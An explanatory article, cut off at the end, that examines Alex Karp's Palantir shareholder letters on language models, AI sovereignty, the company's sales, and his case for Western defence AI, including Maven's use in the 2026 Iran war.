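# Alex Karp's Palantir shareholder letters on AI and the contest between the West and its adversaries

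## What are Karp's shareholder letters, and how did they come to be about AI?

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that sells data platforms to armies, intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and businesses. Alex Karp, its co-founder and chief executive, has published a signed letter to shareholders with each quarter's results since May 2022. He reports revenue and profit in the letters, but devotes much of the space to war, national identity, the failings of Silicon Valley and, since the spring of 2023, artificial intelligence.

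### Palantir and its software

Karp and his co-founders started Palantir in 2003 to build software for defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir's *Annual Letter from the Chief Executive Officer* (2022) describes the company at its start as "about five people and an idea for a product", competing with incumbents that had tens of thousands of employees. Business customers came later and for a long time brought in less revenue. *Palantir's CEO Just Sent Wall Street a Message It Won't Soon Forget* (South, 2026) reports that revenue from American companies overtook revenue from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, at $984 million to $953 million.

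These customers buy, roughly, a working model of their own organization. A large institution may keep its records in tens of thousands of separate tables. Palantir's software joins them in a layer the company calls the ontology, which represents the data as objects, the relations between them and the actions a user may take on them. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Palantir announced in April 2023, connects this layer to large language models, AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions and operate other software.

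One of Karp's own examples shows how a language model and an ontology work together. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 330*, an issue of an AI newsletter, quotes a question that Karp imagined a military customer typing into AIP, asking which special forces units are nearest to enemy tanks and have enough Javelin anti-tank missiles to attack. A language model on its own has no data on where the units are or what they carry. In an ontology, each unit can be an object with a position and a stock of missiles, and each tank sighting can be another object with a position. The model then only has to turn the question into a search that measures the distances and excludes units with too few missiles. In a demonstration video that Fortune (2023) described, the platform also proposed battle plans and sent them to commanding officers, while the client decided which data the models could access and what they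 could do on a person's behalf.

### The letters as documents

Palantir's *Events*, the results calendar on the company's investor site, lists seventeen quarterly letters from 9 May 2022 to 4 May 2026. Two more followed, in August and November 2026. Mathews reports in *How Palantir's CEO forged a connection with investors* (Fortune, October 2025) that the letters run from a few hundred to 1,500 words and that Palantir publishes them in English, French and German. Karp writes them with Nicholas Zamiska, who works in the chief executive's office and co-wrote Karp's book *The Technological Republic* (2025), which expands on many of the same points. Lisa Gordon, Palantir's head of communications, told Mathews that she reads the letters before they are published but "never" edits them.

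On results days Palantir also issues a press release and holds an earnings call. The press release contains the financial tables, the forecast for the coming quarter, a short statement in Karp's name and a web address for the letter. The call is a live webcast, in which Karp speaks more loosely than he writes. The company also files a notice called Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, but has not always attached the letter. In November 2022 it attached both the letter and the press release as exhibits. Palantir's *Form 8-K* (2025), for that August's results, attaches only the press release and mentions that the company has posted a letter on its website.

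Palantir's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022), the November exhibit, ends with a long legal warning that its forecasts may prove wrong and that the company has not independently verified outside statistics. The letter is not an audited document, and its claims about where AI is heading are a chief executive's opinion.

Press coverage often fails to distinguish these documents. Fortune (2025), reporting on the August 2025 results, mentioned Karp's exuberance on the call and in the letter, then quoted "This was a phenomenal quarter", which is the first sentence of his statement in the press release. Karp's much-repeated wish of November 2026, that those who had mocked Palantir's small investors should now be "suffering", comes from the earnings call, as South makes clear. The "mini manifesto" that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful'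 and 'middling'* was a company post summarizing the book, not a shareholder letter.

Karp gave Mathews several reasons for writing the letters. He had never wanted to hold earnings calls, which he thought were "BS", and the letters let him address people who invest their own money and want to understand the business. Palantir's work is contentious, including its work for Israel's military and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that carries out deportations, and Karp said he would rather address the controversy than avoid it. He also wants the letters to show the "rigor of thought" behind the company's decisions. He describes them as "a meandering proclamation of things we believe to be true", set out so that readers can find the assumptions and argue with them. That description is fair, since the letters tend to make assertions in short numbered sections and seldom give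 arguments for them.

### Before AI: 2020 to 2022

Karp was writing to investors in a political style before the quarterly letters began. When Palantir filed to go public in August 2020, he sent a letter with the filing that began "Our welfare and security depend on effective software". Shen (2020), in *Palantir's filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, found that it read more like a political text than the usual message to investors. Patriotism and criticism of Silicon Valley have remained themes of his letters.

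In his annual letter of February 2022, Karp criticises the big consumer internet companies for extracting personal information and selling it to advertisers, so that "we are the product for sale" and the software has little substance. He calls such software "essentially parasitic" and says Palantir earns its money from its software, not from its customers' data. He also objects that a "technocratic elite" in Silicon Valley believes the great moral questions are settled, and that a governing class enjoys the protection of a military whose burdens it does not share. Karp responds by siding openly with American defence, and he acknowledges that lives have been "saved and taken" as a result of Palantir's products. The letter mentions neither AI nor the West.

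Russia invaded Ukraine ten days later. In the first letter of the quarterly series, on 9 May 2022, Karp described a world "at an inflection point" and warned that it was underestimating the risk of nuclear conflict in Europe, as Marquardt reported in *Peter Thiel's surveillance firm warns the world 'significantly underestimates' the risk* (2022). He also drew a commercial conclusion, writing "This is our moment" in a passage that Marquardt quotes, and presented Palantir to investors as having the resilience of a defence contractor and the growth of a software firm. The shares fell by more than 20 per cent that day. From then on, the letters pair danger abroad with demand for the product, and a reader has to keep in mind that Karp gains if people believe in both.

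By November 2022, Karp's language had hardened. "Our software is at war, in Europe and around the world," he wrote, and he called software the means by which nations "impose and defend their values". The letter mentions AI once, in a sentence about contracts. Palantir had signed $1.3 billion of them that quarter, including $987 million with the US government, and Karp attributed the increase mainly to work that brought AI and machine learning to soldiers on the front lines. The letter also describes the ontology, without naming it, as a system in which users build "an architecture of the world within which they operate" and create objects to which data attaches. Karp thought such systems were so hard to build that few rivals would try. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey it, using it to mock managers who announce software plans and never carry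 them out.

Karp had made the main parts of his later argument before he added language models to it. He had already claimed that Silicon Valley had wasted its talent, that software decided wars, and that the valuable thing was the platform that connected an institution's data.

### The turn in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after that letter. Karp responded with a letter outside the quarterly schedule, which a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare* dates to the Friday before 10 April 2023 (7 April). The letter announced that Palantir would "shortly" release AIP, and it relied on military examples, including the question about Javelin missiles. In the passage that Clark quotes, Karp says customers would use the new models alongside Palantir's older machine learning tools, "directly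 in our existing platforms". Palantir proposed to supply the layer between such models and a customer's data rather than build a rival to ChatGPT, and it already had the ontology to serve as that layer.

The company took the same message to the Senate on 19 April, when its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, testified to a subcommittee about AI in defence. Sankar's *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (2023) calls the effective and ethical deployment of AI, including language models, one of the most important subjects facing the Department of Defense and the country.

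Karp's quarterly letter of 8 May then linked AI to the contest between political systems. In a passage quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, he discussed using the new models with "privately held datasets" and said the software industry would have to build guardrails if democracies were to accept the models. He added that undemocratic regimes would not let "such moral considerations" restrain their own development of AI. Karp names no country in the quoted passage. On the call the same day, he said more bluntly that with the technology in the right hands "you have a weapon that will allow you to win".

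The letters took up AI when Palantir needed to give customers a new reason to buy. Its growth had slowed from 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2022 to 18 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, and the company now described demand for its AI products as "without precedent", according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Gains After Posting Rosy Forecast, Touting Demand for AI Tools* (2023). Karp had been writing about software and war for years, so the timing does not make his conviction insincere. For the next three years, sales figures would be his favourite evidence that the argument was right.

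Karp has continued to write about AI in the letters, along with other subjects. In August 2025, according to The Star's *Palantir Tech reports 48% sales incease in 2Q* (2025), he credited language models and the chips that run them with helping Palantir's growth, and described the company's sceptics as "defanged and bent into a kind of submission". In the next letter, of November 2025, he called for a return to "a shared national experience", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Thinks the Haters Are 'Confounded' By His Success*. The August 2026 letter, which Evans (2026) printed in *Can Palantir CEO Alexander Karp Overhaul Software Industry's Behavior?*, is almost entirely about AI.

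The table lists every letter from 2023 onward. "Excerpts" in the last column means the description is based on passages quoted in the press, and a dash means the letter is listed only by date.

| Date | Main subject, and any thinker invoked | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2023 | Annual letter, with the 2022 results | – |
| 7 April 2023 (off schedule) | Announcement of AIP, with military examples | Excerpts, Clark |
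| 8 May 2023 | Language models on private data; guardrails; undemocratic regimes | Excerpts, The Stack |
| 7 August and 2 November 2023 | Quarterly results | – |
| 5 February, 6 May, 5 August and 4 November 2024 | Quarterly results | – |
| 3 February and 5 May 2025 | Quarterly results | – |
| 4 August 2025 | Growth from language models and chips; defeated sceptics | Excerpts, The Star |
| 3 November 2025 | Shared national identity | Excerpts, Gizmodo |
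| 2 February and 4 May 2026 | Quarterly results | – |
| 3 August 2026 | AI sovereignty and the "language labs"; "Marxist overtones" | Printed by Evans |
| 2 November 2026 | Quarterly results | – |

According to Mathews, the letters also refer to Saint Augustine, Richard Nixon, the French novelist Michel Houellebecq and the political scientist Samuel Huntington.

### Is the West in every letter?

According to Mathews, the idea that America leads the West and that the West is superior to the rest of the world is fundamental to Palantir. Karp told her that this idea is "basically in every letter", but the letters only partly support his claim.

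Karp never uses the term "the West" in the letter of November 2022. The countries he criticizes there are American allies. He faults continental Europe, and Germany by name, for being slower than the United States to adopt software that upsets old habits. In the annual letter of February 2022, he praises the "singular ability" of American institutions to adapt and doesn't mention a wider civilization. Both letters express a belief in America, but not the larger belief in a superior West that Karp described to Mathews. The letter of May 2023, which distinguishes democratic from undemocratic regimes, comes closer. So does the letter of November 2025, in which Karp calls for a common identity that puts forward certain values and ways of living "at the exclusion of others".

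The August 2026 letter, written after the interview, describes a threat from the companies that make language models and mentions no foreign adversary. Karp refers once to "our civilization", whose entire written work the models have ingested. He accuses the companies of wanting to capture their customers' knowledge and turn those customers into "vassal states", and promises that Palantir will never enter "a parasitic relationship" with its own customers. In February 2022 he had also used "parasitic" to describe the software that sold people's data to advertisers.

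## How do the letters say the AI race will unfold?

Karp has made his forecast piecemeal since 2023, in the letters and in the press releases and earnings calls of the same days. He expects language models to become useful once an institution connects them to its private data, and then to become cheap and interchangeable. He also expects institutions that rebuild themselves around the technology to pull ahead of those that don't. In 2026 he added that the companies that make the models want to take over their customers' businesses, and that the customers are in revolt.

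### Private data and cheap models, 2023 to 2025

Models trained on public text lack private data such as a hospital's bed records or an army's ammunition stocks. In his May 2023 letter, which The Stack quotes, Karp therefore proposed connecting the models to such data. In its press release, Palantir (2023) repeated his statement that demand for AIP was "without precedent."

Customers' interest had not yet produced much revenue when Karp described it. Palantir's revenue growth slowed further in the next quarter, to 13 per cent, but it has accelerated in every quarter since, according to The Information (2026). Karp was right that the interest would lead to faster growth.

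Palantir's growth had reached 36 per cent by the last quarter of 2024, according to Fintool's *Palantir* (2025). In the February 2025 letter that accompanied those results, Karp wrote that the AI revolution was in its "first act" and that he expected it to last for decades. He added that Palantir had been "preparing for this moment diligently" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Palantir US enterprise demand surges as Q4, 2025 outlook strong*, 2025). His forecast is hard to prove wrong because it covers decades and he gave no intermediate dates.

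The press release of the same day contained a more testable claim, that the commoditization of language models was now a fact. Buyers choose a commodity, such as copper, mainly on price, because one supplier's product is as good as another's. If the same becomes true of models, competition will push their price towards the cost of running them, and profit will move to whoever controls something scarcer. Karp thinks the scarce thing is software for using models inside an institution. He has an obvious interest in this being true, since Palantir develops no large language models of its own. According to The Information, Palantir spent only $22 million on capital investment in the first six months of 2026, when its operations brought in $2.1 billion of cash.

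On the August 2025 call, Palantir's executives also argued that language models "simply don't work" in real settings on their own, Fortune reported. Around the same time, Karp told CNBC that he wanted Palantir to bring in ten times the revenue with 3,600 employees, down from 4,100. He evidently expects institutions that adopt AI well, including Palantir, to do more with fewer people.

### Haves and have-nots

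By February 2026 Karp was calling the trend "commodity cognition" and taking credit for naming it first, in remarks Fortune (2026) quoted on results day. But if everyone can buy the same reasoning ability, some institutions must be pulling ahead for another reason. On the earnings call, Karp attributed the difference to their willingness to overhaul themselves around the software. He divided countries and institutions into AI "haves" and "have-nots" on this basis and criticised Canada and much of Europe for falling behind, as Fortune (2026) reported two days later.

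Karp's evidence was Palantir's own sales. Its American business had grown by 93 per cent in a year and brought in 77 per cent of revenue. This reasoning is partly circular, because a country counts as ahead if it buys from Palantir. A German manufacturer that had rebuilt its factories around a competitor's software would appear to be behind in these figures.

### The August 2026 letter

In July 2026, leading up to his next letter, Karp complained on CNBC that AI labs overcharged for tokens, the fragments of text by which they bill for their models, and said his customers were "livid". Palantir then published a white paper, *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which lists 15 measures businesses and public authorities could take to guard against labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (2026) describes both the complaint and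 the white paper.

In the letter of 3 August, which Evans printed, Karp escalates the complaint to a "revolution for independence and AI sovereignty". He does not define AI sovereignty, but he lists what customers want to control: their data, the prompts they feed to the models and, above all, their "organizational and business intelligence". He also calls this intelligence their "alpha", an investor's word for returns above the market's. The "language labs", he writes, are "structurally designed to capture" this knowledge. By writing "structurally", he claims that the labs' business leads to this whatever anyone intends, and avoids accusing any lab of breaking a contract. He repeats the hedge later with "knowingly or otherwise".

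Karp's letter does not explain how a company's know-how would reach its competitors, but Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer and chief legal officer, did so on the call. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Declares War on AI Labs* (Evans, 2026) reports Taylor as saying that companies pay to hand over their secrets, which then become training data for "all future models". A competitor could in effect buy the same know-how by paying for access to the next model.

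Karp writes that his customers "have declined" the status of "vassal states" and that Palantir has benefited from their revolt. A vassal state keeps its own ruler but owes obedience and tribute to a stronger one. As a vassal of an AI lab, a company would keep its name and staff but depend on the lab for its thinking and pay for each use.

Karp writes, "There are Marxist overtones and undertones to our business," and then accuses many model builders of intending to capture "the means of production of their purported partners". For Marx, the means of production were the factories, machines, land and tools, and whoever owned them could pay workers less than their labour produced. Karp puts the customer company in the worker's place and its know-how in the place of the machines. The analogy is loose because Karp's companies, unlike Marx's workers, own their means of production and fear losing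 them, which makes them more like craftsmen about to lose their workshops. The letter doesn't discuss employees as a class, except for Palantir's own "minuscule and shrinking" sales staff, whose small size Karp counts as an achievement.

Karp then contrasts two ways of charging, writing that Palantir earns its money "as a derivative of value creation" and not from "clicks or tokens or chats". These create different incentives, since a lab that bills by the token earns the same amount whether or not the answer was useful, while a supplier that takes a share of the gains earns money only once there are gains. But Karp describes no contract terms in the letter and does not explain how the value is measured. South reports that Karp said on the November 2026 call that new deals now start at around $25 million, up from $250,000. Unless such a contract ties payment to results, the customer commits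 most of the money before there is a gain to share.

### From foreign states to American labs

The rivals in Karp's May 2023 letter were undemocratic regimes, but in his August 2026 letter they are American companies. He now describes these companies in words taken from international politics, including independence, sovereignty, vassals and revolt.

Business explains much of the change. In 2023 the labs made models that Palantir wanted to use in its platform. By 2026 they were selling finished products to Palantir's customers. *Palantir喊出“忍无可忍”的背后*, a report by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House official responsible for AI, listing Anthropic's products for science, security, law and coding. Sacks said each product entered a field already served by companies that had built on Anthropic's models. Palantir's main product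 also sits between the models and the customer, and Karp acknowledged that he was not neutral.

Karp still describes a contest between the West and its adversaries. On the August call he described a future in which people have no jobs and "adversaries win", and he blamed it on a small group who "don't support war fighters". He said that where his listeners stood would affect "whether America and the West win". In this account, the labs weaken the West from within by taking its wealth while refusing to help defend it. Karp left that argument out of the letter, so shareholders who read only the letter would have learned about a fight over business software.

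The November 2026 letter again divides institutions into winners and losers, but more harshly. In the February letter, the have-nots were only falling behind. Karp now writes that every industry in the world will "either be remade or set briskly aside", and he names banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). In the passages Gerut quotes, Karp does not mention a foreign state or attack the labs.

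24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) quotes a second statement from the same day, in which Karp sees "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" of his 30 years in business. A companion article, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026), attributes to the call his remark that the moment is "purpose-built for Palantir". But both articles are time-stamped 4:06 p.m., and the call began at 5 p.m., according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The words must therefore come from the written results, either the press release or the letter.

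In the companion statement, Karp also explains why he expects the gap to widen. He describes a "self-improvement loop" that uses fine-tuned open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so a customer can run the model on its own machines and fine-tune it by training it further on examples from its own work. Better models should then improve the work, which should supply better examples for training. An institution that starts late would have to catch up with a competitor that is still improving.

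### What Palantir's sales can show

Karp treats Palantir's remarkable results as proof of his forecast. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars, with a dash where the source has no breakdown.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | US commercial | US government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 525 | 18% | – | – | Bloomberg |
| Q2 2023 | 533 | 13% | – | – | The Information |
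| Q4 2024 | 828 | 36% | 214 | 343 | Fintool |
| Q3 2025 | about 1,200 | 63% | 397 | 486 | Gerut |
| Q2 2026 | about 1,900 | 93% | 764 | 809 | Evans |
| Q3 2026 | 2,313 | 96% | 984 | 953 | South |

Between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's sales to American companies grew more than fourfold and its sales to the US government nearly threefold. Sales everywhere else rose by only about 40 per cent, from roughly $270 million to $376 million. The United States now supplies 84 per cent of Palantir's revenue.

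These figures are strong evidence that American institutions want Palantir's software, but weaker evidence of a revolt against the labs. A company that adopts language models faster will probably buy more from both Palantir and OpenAI. To show a revolt, Karp would need evidence that the labs' business sales had suffered, and he gives no such figure in the August letter. The Stack observed only that his attacks on the labs did not seem to have hurt demand for Palantir among its American business customers.

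The figures in the letters contain almost nothing about a race between states. They do not cover how fast Chinese or Russian institutions are adopting AI, or whether adoption makes an army or an economy stronger. Palantir's slow growth outside America could mean that Europe is behind, as Karp believes, or that Europeans prefer not to buy from Palantir.

Even as a measure of demand, revenue lags. The value of new contracts signed in the third quarter of 2026 rose only 6 per cent from a year earlier, to $2.9 billion. In the second quarter it had risen 49 per cent, to $3.4 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir's Q2 shines, CEO Karp says it's benefiting from LLM economics revolt* (2026). Large contracts make this figure volatile, and one weak quarter is not a trend, but the slowdown fits poorly with Karp's description of the market as "insatiable".

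### Are the models interchangeable?

"The models are commodities," Sankar said on the August 2026 call. As evidence, he said that within 24 hours of installing Nemotron Ultra, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, Palantir had found five production tasks on which the model beat the frontier labs' models without extra training. Sankar concluded that the labs tune their models to do well on a handful of public benchmarks and that each customer should build its own benchmarks. The advice is sensible, but in Evans's report of the test, Sankar did not say how many tasks Palantir had tried or how it scored them. Without those details, readers can't judge whether five wins support his claim.

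Price competition lends some support to Karp's view. Constellation Research has reported that SpaceXAI and Meta are putting pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices.

However, the gap in quality has not closed. In December 2026 the strongest public models are closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Any given level of ability therefore soon becomes cheap and widely available, but the newest level isn't yet. Karp's claim of February 2025 was right about the abilities models had last year, but wrong about the frontier. A company that uses models to sort invoices can already treat them as a commodity, but one that needs the best available model for drug design or cyberdefence will keep paying a lab extra for it.

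Politics can also make models hard to swap. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, treats a dispute between Anthropic and the US military as a danger to Palantir. If other labs' models were just as good, Palantir could have replaced Anthropic's and ignored the dispute.

Karp calls models commodities and their makers a threat, which seems contradictory because sellers of a commodity usually have little power over their customers. The two claims can be reconciled if commoditization causes the threat, since a lab that earns little from a cheap model has more reason to move into its customers' markets, where the profit is. But Sacks, whose account of the threat resembles Karp's, thinks the labs first dominate the model layer and then use that position to capture profitable industries. They could not do so if customers could freely switch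 between models. Karp can fairly say that models are getting cheaper and that their makers are expanding, but not that models are fully interchangeable while their makers have customers in their power.

Bao reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated policies rule out training on business customers' data, which contradicts Taylor's account of secrets ending up in future models. Neither company had answered Karp publicly when Bao wrote, and an unnamed insider at one lab said it would be foolish to respond to a man promoting his own interests. Even without training on a customer's data, a lab could notice which uses of its models were growing and enter that customer's market. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a similar worry at Stanford, where he said he was not sure how a company that merely consumes a foundation model could retain its value. Like Karp, he has a commercial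 interest in the matter, since Microsoft also sells business software.

### The race with China

The quality of each side's models affects the geopolitical contest more directly than Palantir's sales do. China leads in open-weight models, and an institution that wants to own its model outright has to start from open weights. Karp has not addressed this difficulty in the letters. Palantir has chosen Nvidia's Nemotron, which keeps the whole system American, though it is somewhat worse than the best Chinese models. Western companies that follow Karp's advice on sovereignty but don't share his politics may well choose a Chinese model.

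America's strength in AI lies largely with the companies Karp attacks, the American labs that build the leading models. If the contest depends on having the most capable models, a successful revolt against those labs could weaken the American side. Karp's position is consistent only if the contest depends on how well institutions use models. He may be right about that, but settling it would require comparing how American and Chinese armies, factories and hospitals perform with the technology, not just comparing models.

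### Palantir's own hold on its customers

Critics have turned Karp's warning about dependence against his own company. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* (2026) argues that in an information economy the means of production include the layer that gathers an institution's scattered data and makes it usable, and Palantir sells that layer. Once the daily work of a ministry runs on it, the ministry cannot easily leave. The article accepts that Karp is right about the labs and objects that he applies the argument to everyone except himself. (It also runs the letter and the call together. The remark that customers pay for the right to have their know-how migrated into a lab's model comes from the call.)

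Some European governments share the concern. The Next Web mentions that the German military rejected Palantir and that there is wider unease about relying on a single American supplier to run government. According to The Stack, several European countries have moved to drop Palantir from public service contracts over sovereignty. They are applying the principle of sovereignty that Karp champions, and they may be have-nots in his scheme partly because they chose not to depend on his company.

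In the August letter Karp calls Palantir "fully aligned with its customers", and on the call he promised those who fine-tune a model on its system that "you own the weights, you own the alpha, you own everything". Owning the weights protects a customer against a lab, because the customer can keep running the model whatever the lab does. It gives less protection against Palantir, because a departing customer would take its data and its model but would have to rebuild the ontology elsewhere, with all the objects, permissions and procedures its staff had defined over the years.

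Palantir's retention figures cannot show whether its customers are delighted or have no practical way to leave. South reports that net dollar retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year ago, was 165 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Karp told shareholders in November 2022 that systems of this kind were so hard to build that few competitors would try. If he is right, dissatisfied customers have few alternatives.

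## Why do the letters say the West must build AI for defence?

In the letters, Karp makes his case for defence work in pieces, often by quoting others. He makes it most fully in two 2023 documents written for other readers. In a New York Times essay of 25 July, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared AI with the atomic bomb and argued against halting AI development. On 6 December he gave the US Senate a *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), which asked for more military spending on AI. Together, the letters and these documents give an argument in five steps.

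1. The West owes its position to force. Karp makes this point in the letter of February 2025 by quoting Samuel Huntington. In the essay he makes it himself, writing that free societies need "hard power" to prevail.
2. AI will decide which countries are strong. Karp told shareholders in November 2022 that Palantir's software was "at war", but the general claim that "hard power in this century will be built on software" comes from the essay.
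3. Adversaries will build military AI whatever the West does. The letter of May 2023 contains a version of this about "undemocratic regimes", though a later article in The Stack places the same words on that quarter's earnings call. "Our adversaries will not pause" comes from the essay, and Karp names China and Russia in the Senate statement.
4. The engineers whom the military needs work in an industry that is reluctant to serve it. Karp argues this at length in the essay. In the February 2025 letter he warned American companies against technical complacency, according to The Edge Singapore. In the May 2025 letter, which Newsio (2025) quotes, he recalls that Silicon Valley "cast out and nearly discarded" Palantir.
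5. The technology industry must therefore build for defence. Karp draws this conclusion in the essay and the Senate statement, where he urges wary executives "to reconsider". In the passages quoted from the May 2025 letter, he speaks only for Palantir, whose commitment to the US military "remains steadfast".

The first four steps show at most that the military needs these engineers, so Karp adds a claim that they have a duty to work for it. In the essay he calls this duty a debt to the nation whose protection made their fortunes possible. In the May 2025 letter he cites Saint Augustine, who taught that since nobody can do good to everyone, people should "pay special regard" to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to them. But Augustine's rule is about how to share out help. It doesn't settle how much harm a person may do to strangers for the sake of neighbours, which is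 the question that troubles engineers who refuse to work on weapons.

### Huntington and organized violence

Karp ended the February 2025 letter with a passage from Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), which argued that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. In the lines The Stack reproduced, Huntington attributes the rise of the West to "its superiority in applying organized violence", not to better ideas, values or religion. He adds that Westerners often forget this and non-Westerners never do.

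The passage comes from a historical chapter in which Huntington explains how Europeans came to rule most of the world after 1500. He credits better organization, discipline and training, and later the weapons and transport of the Industrial Revolution. An ellipsis in the quotation replaces a short parenthesis in which he notes that Western ideas converted few people in other civilizations. He describes conquest without celebrating it or proposing to repeat it.

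Karp could quote with approval some of the recommendations at the end of Huntington's book. Huntington wanted the West to keep its technological and military superiority and to limit the military power of Islamic states and of China and its neighbours. He also wanted Americans to reaffirm their Western identity. But he warned that Western intervention in other civilizations was probably the most dangerous source of instability in the world, and he proposed that the major powers stay out of conflicts within other civilizations. He called the belief that Western culture is universal false, immoral and dangerous. The quotation in the letter conveys his support for a well-armed West but not his view that it should largely keep to itself.

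The quotation is also in tension with Karp's belief, which he described to Mathews, that the West is superior. If violence explains the West's success, that success is not evidence for its values, though the values could still be good and have survived through force without having caused the victory. Karp adds to the problem in the May 2025 letter, where he writes that cultures and companies must over time be judged "by their fruits", a phrase from the Gospel of Matthew. If the fruits are wealth and power, this test favours whichever culture fought best. He could answer that he means how freely and how well people live, but then he would have to argue from those things rather than from military history. Huntington avoided the difficulty by valuing Western civilization for being unique, without ranking it above the others.

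### The cultural premise

Any country could use Karp's first three premises to justify building AI for defence. A Chinese official could tell engineers in Shenzhen that China's safety depends on force, that AI will decide how strong China is and that the Americans will not pause. Karp therefore needs a reason to want the West in particular to win, and he gives a cultural one in the letter of 3 November 2025.

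Karp writes that the "rejection of any shared and defined sense of common culture" has had "significant costs" in America and elsewhere, as quoted in *Palantir quarterly revenue hits $1.2B, though shares dip in after-hours trading* (Mathews, 2025). In extracts that Gizmodo printed, he calls for a return to "a shared national experience". Pluralism is the view that people of different cultures and convictions can share a country without adopting one set of values. Karp calls the kind he sees around him "vacant and neutered and hollow", and writes that it was a mistake "to casually proclaim the equality of all cultures". He answers Yeats's line that the centre cannot hold with "Today, America is the center, and it must hold", which Gizmodo quoted in a separate article.

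This helps the case for defence in two ways. People more readily risk their lives, or turn down easier work, for a country they feel they belong to, so a stronger national identity might persuade reluctant engineers. It also gives Karp a reason beyond self-preservation to prefer an American victory.

The point about motivation is plausible. The point about superiority is much weaker, because denying that all cultures are equal doesn't establish which are better, and in the published extracts Karp names no inferior culture and proposes no way to measure cultures. He also doesn't need the claim, since someone who thinks it pointless to rank cultures can still prefer a government that citizens can vote out. UnHerd reported that Karp made an argument of this sort to Axios, saying Westerners "will have far fewer rights" if America loses its lead in AI. That argument compares political systems,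 and there is far more evidence about those than about the worth of whole cultures.

A common identity might also suppress the self-criticism that Karp values. According to Wisdom of Crowds, he concedes in his book that the West has its own sins and suggests that its willingness to criticise itself is part of its strength. By that standard, the Google employees who protested against military work in 2018 were showing one of the West's strengths, but in the essay he treats their protest as evidence that engineers have drifted away from the American public.

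### Software as military power

Karp's case for the military value of AI rests largely on deterrence, preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. In the essay he quotes the game theorist Thomas Schelling: "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Schelling argued that a weapon can shape a negotiation without anyone firing it, if the other side believes its owner would. Karp concludes that adversaries will punish any hesitation over military AI.

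In a 2024 interview with the New York Times, Karp argued that nuclear weapons no longer suffice as a deterrent because the West is very unlikely to use them, "whereas our adversaries might" (Fortune, 2024). He urged the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed and said a three-front war against China, Russia and Iran was "very likely". His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a threat deters better when a country might carry it out. But the country's leaders will also be more tempted to use such a weapon.

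Karp's Senate statement is more practical. He lists uses such as spotting unusual ship movements, translating between allies and predicting when equipment will need repair, and says language models would let staff give commands without knowing how to code. He gives no example of a war that AI decided. The Department of Defense had requested $842 billion for 2024, including $1.8 billion, or 0.2 per cent, for AI. Karp wanted 1 per cent, or $8.42 billion. He also suggested that Congress require the department to buy AI from commercial suppliers wherever a product already existed, and to buy software from companies that specialize in it. Palantir is one of the companies that would benefit most from such a law.

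The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a large test of the technology. American forces used Maven, a targeting system that Palantir took on after Google left the project in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

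The causes of the strike are disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

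Even if Palantir's denial is correct, the main question remains open. If an old record listed the building as a military site, software could retrieve that record perfectly and people would still bomb a school. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare lists in advance. Still, software that lets an army strike so quickly also multiplies the checking that people must do. Karp had told the Senate that AI could limit harm to civilians by giving commanders a clearer picture, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did so here until the Pentagon publishes its findings. The speed of the strikes is good evidence that such software increases an army's firepower, but it does little to support the case for deterrence, since the United States was using Maven to attack.

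### Will adversaries pause?

Karp wrote the essay partly to answer a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI and had gathered more than 33,000 signatures. He called fears about AI "not unjustified" and wanted guardrails on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thought a pause would hold back only the countries that respected it. In the Senate statement, he called a pause "unwise" and "impossible".

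Whether Karp is right depends on how each side ranks the possible results. The two tables below are the author's illustration, not Karp's. They rank America's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and China ranks its own results in the same way.

| Prisoner's dilemma (author's illustration) | China restrains itself | China builds |
|---|---|---|
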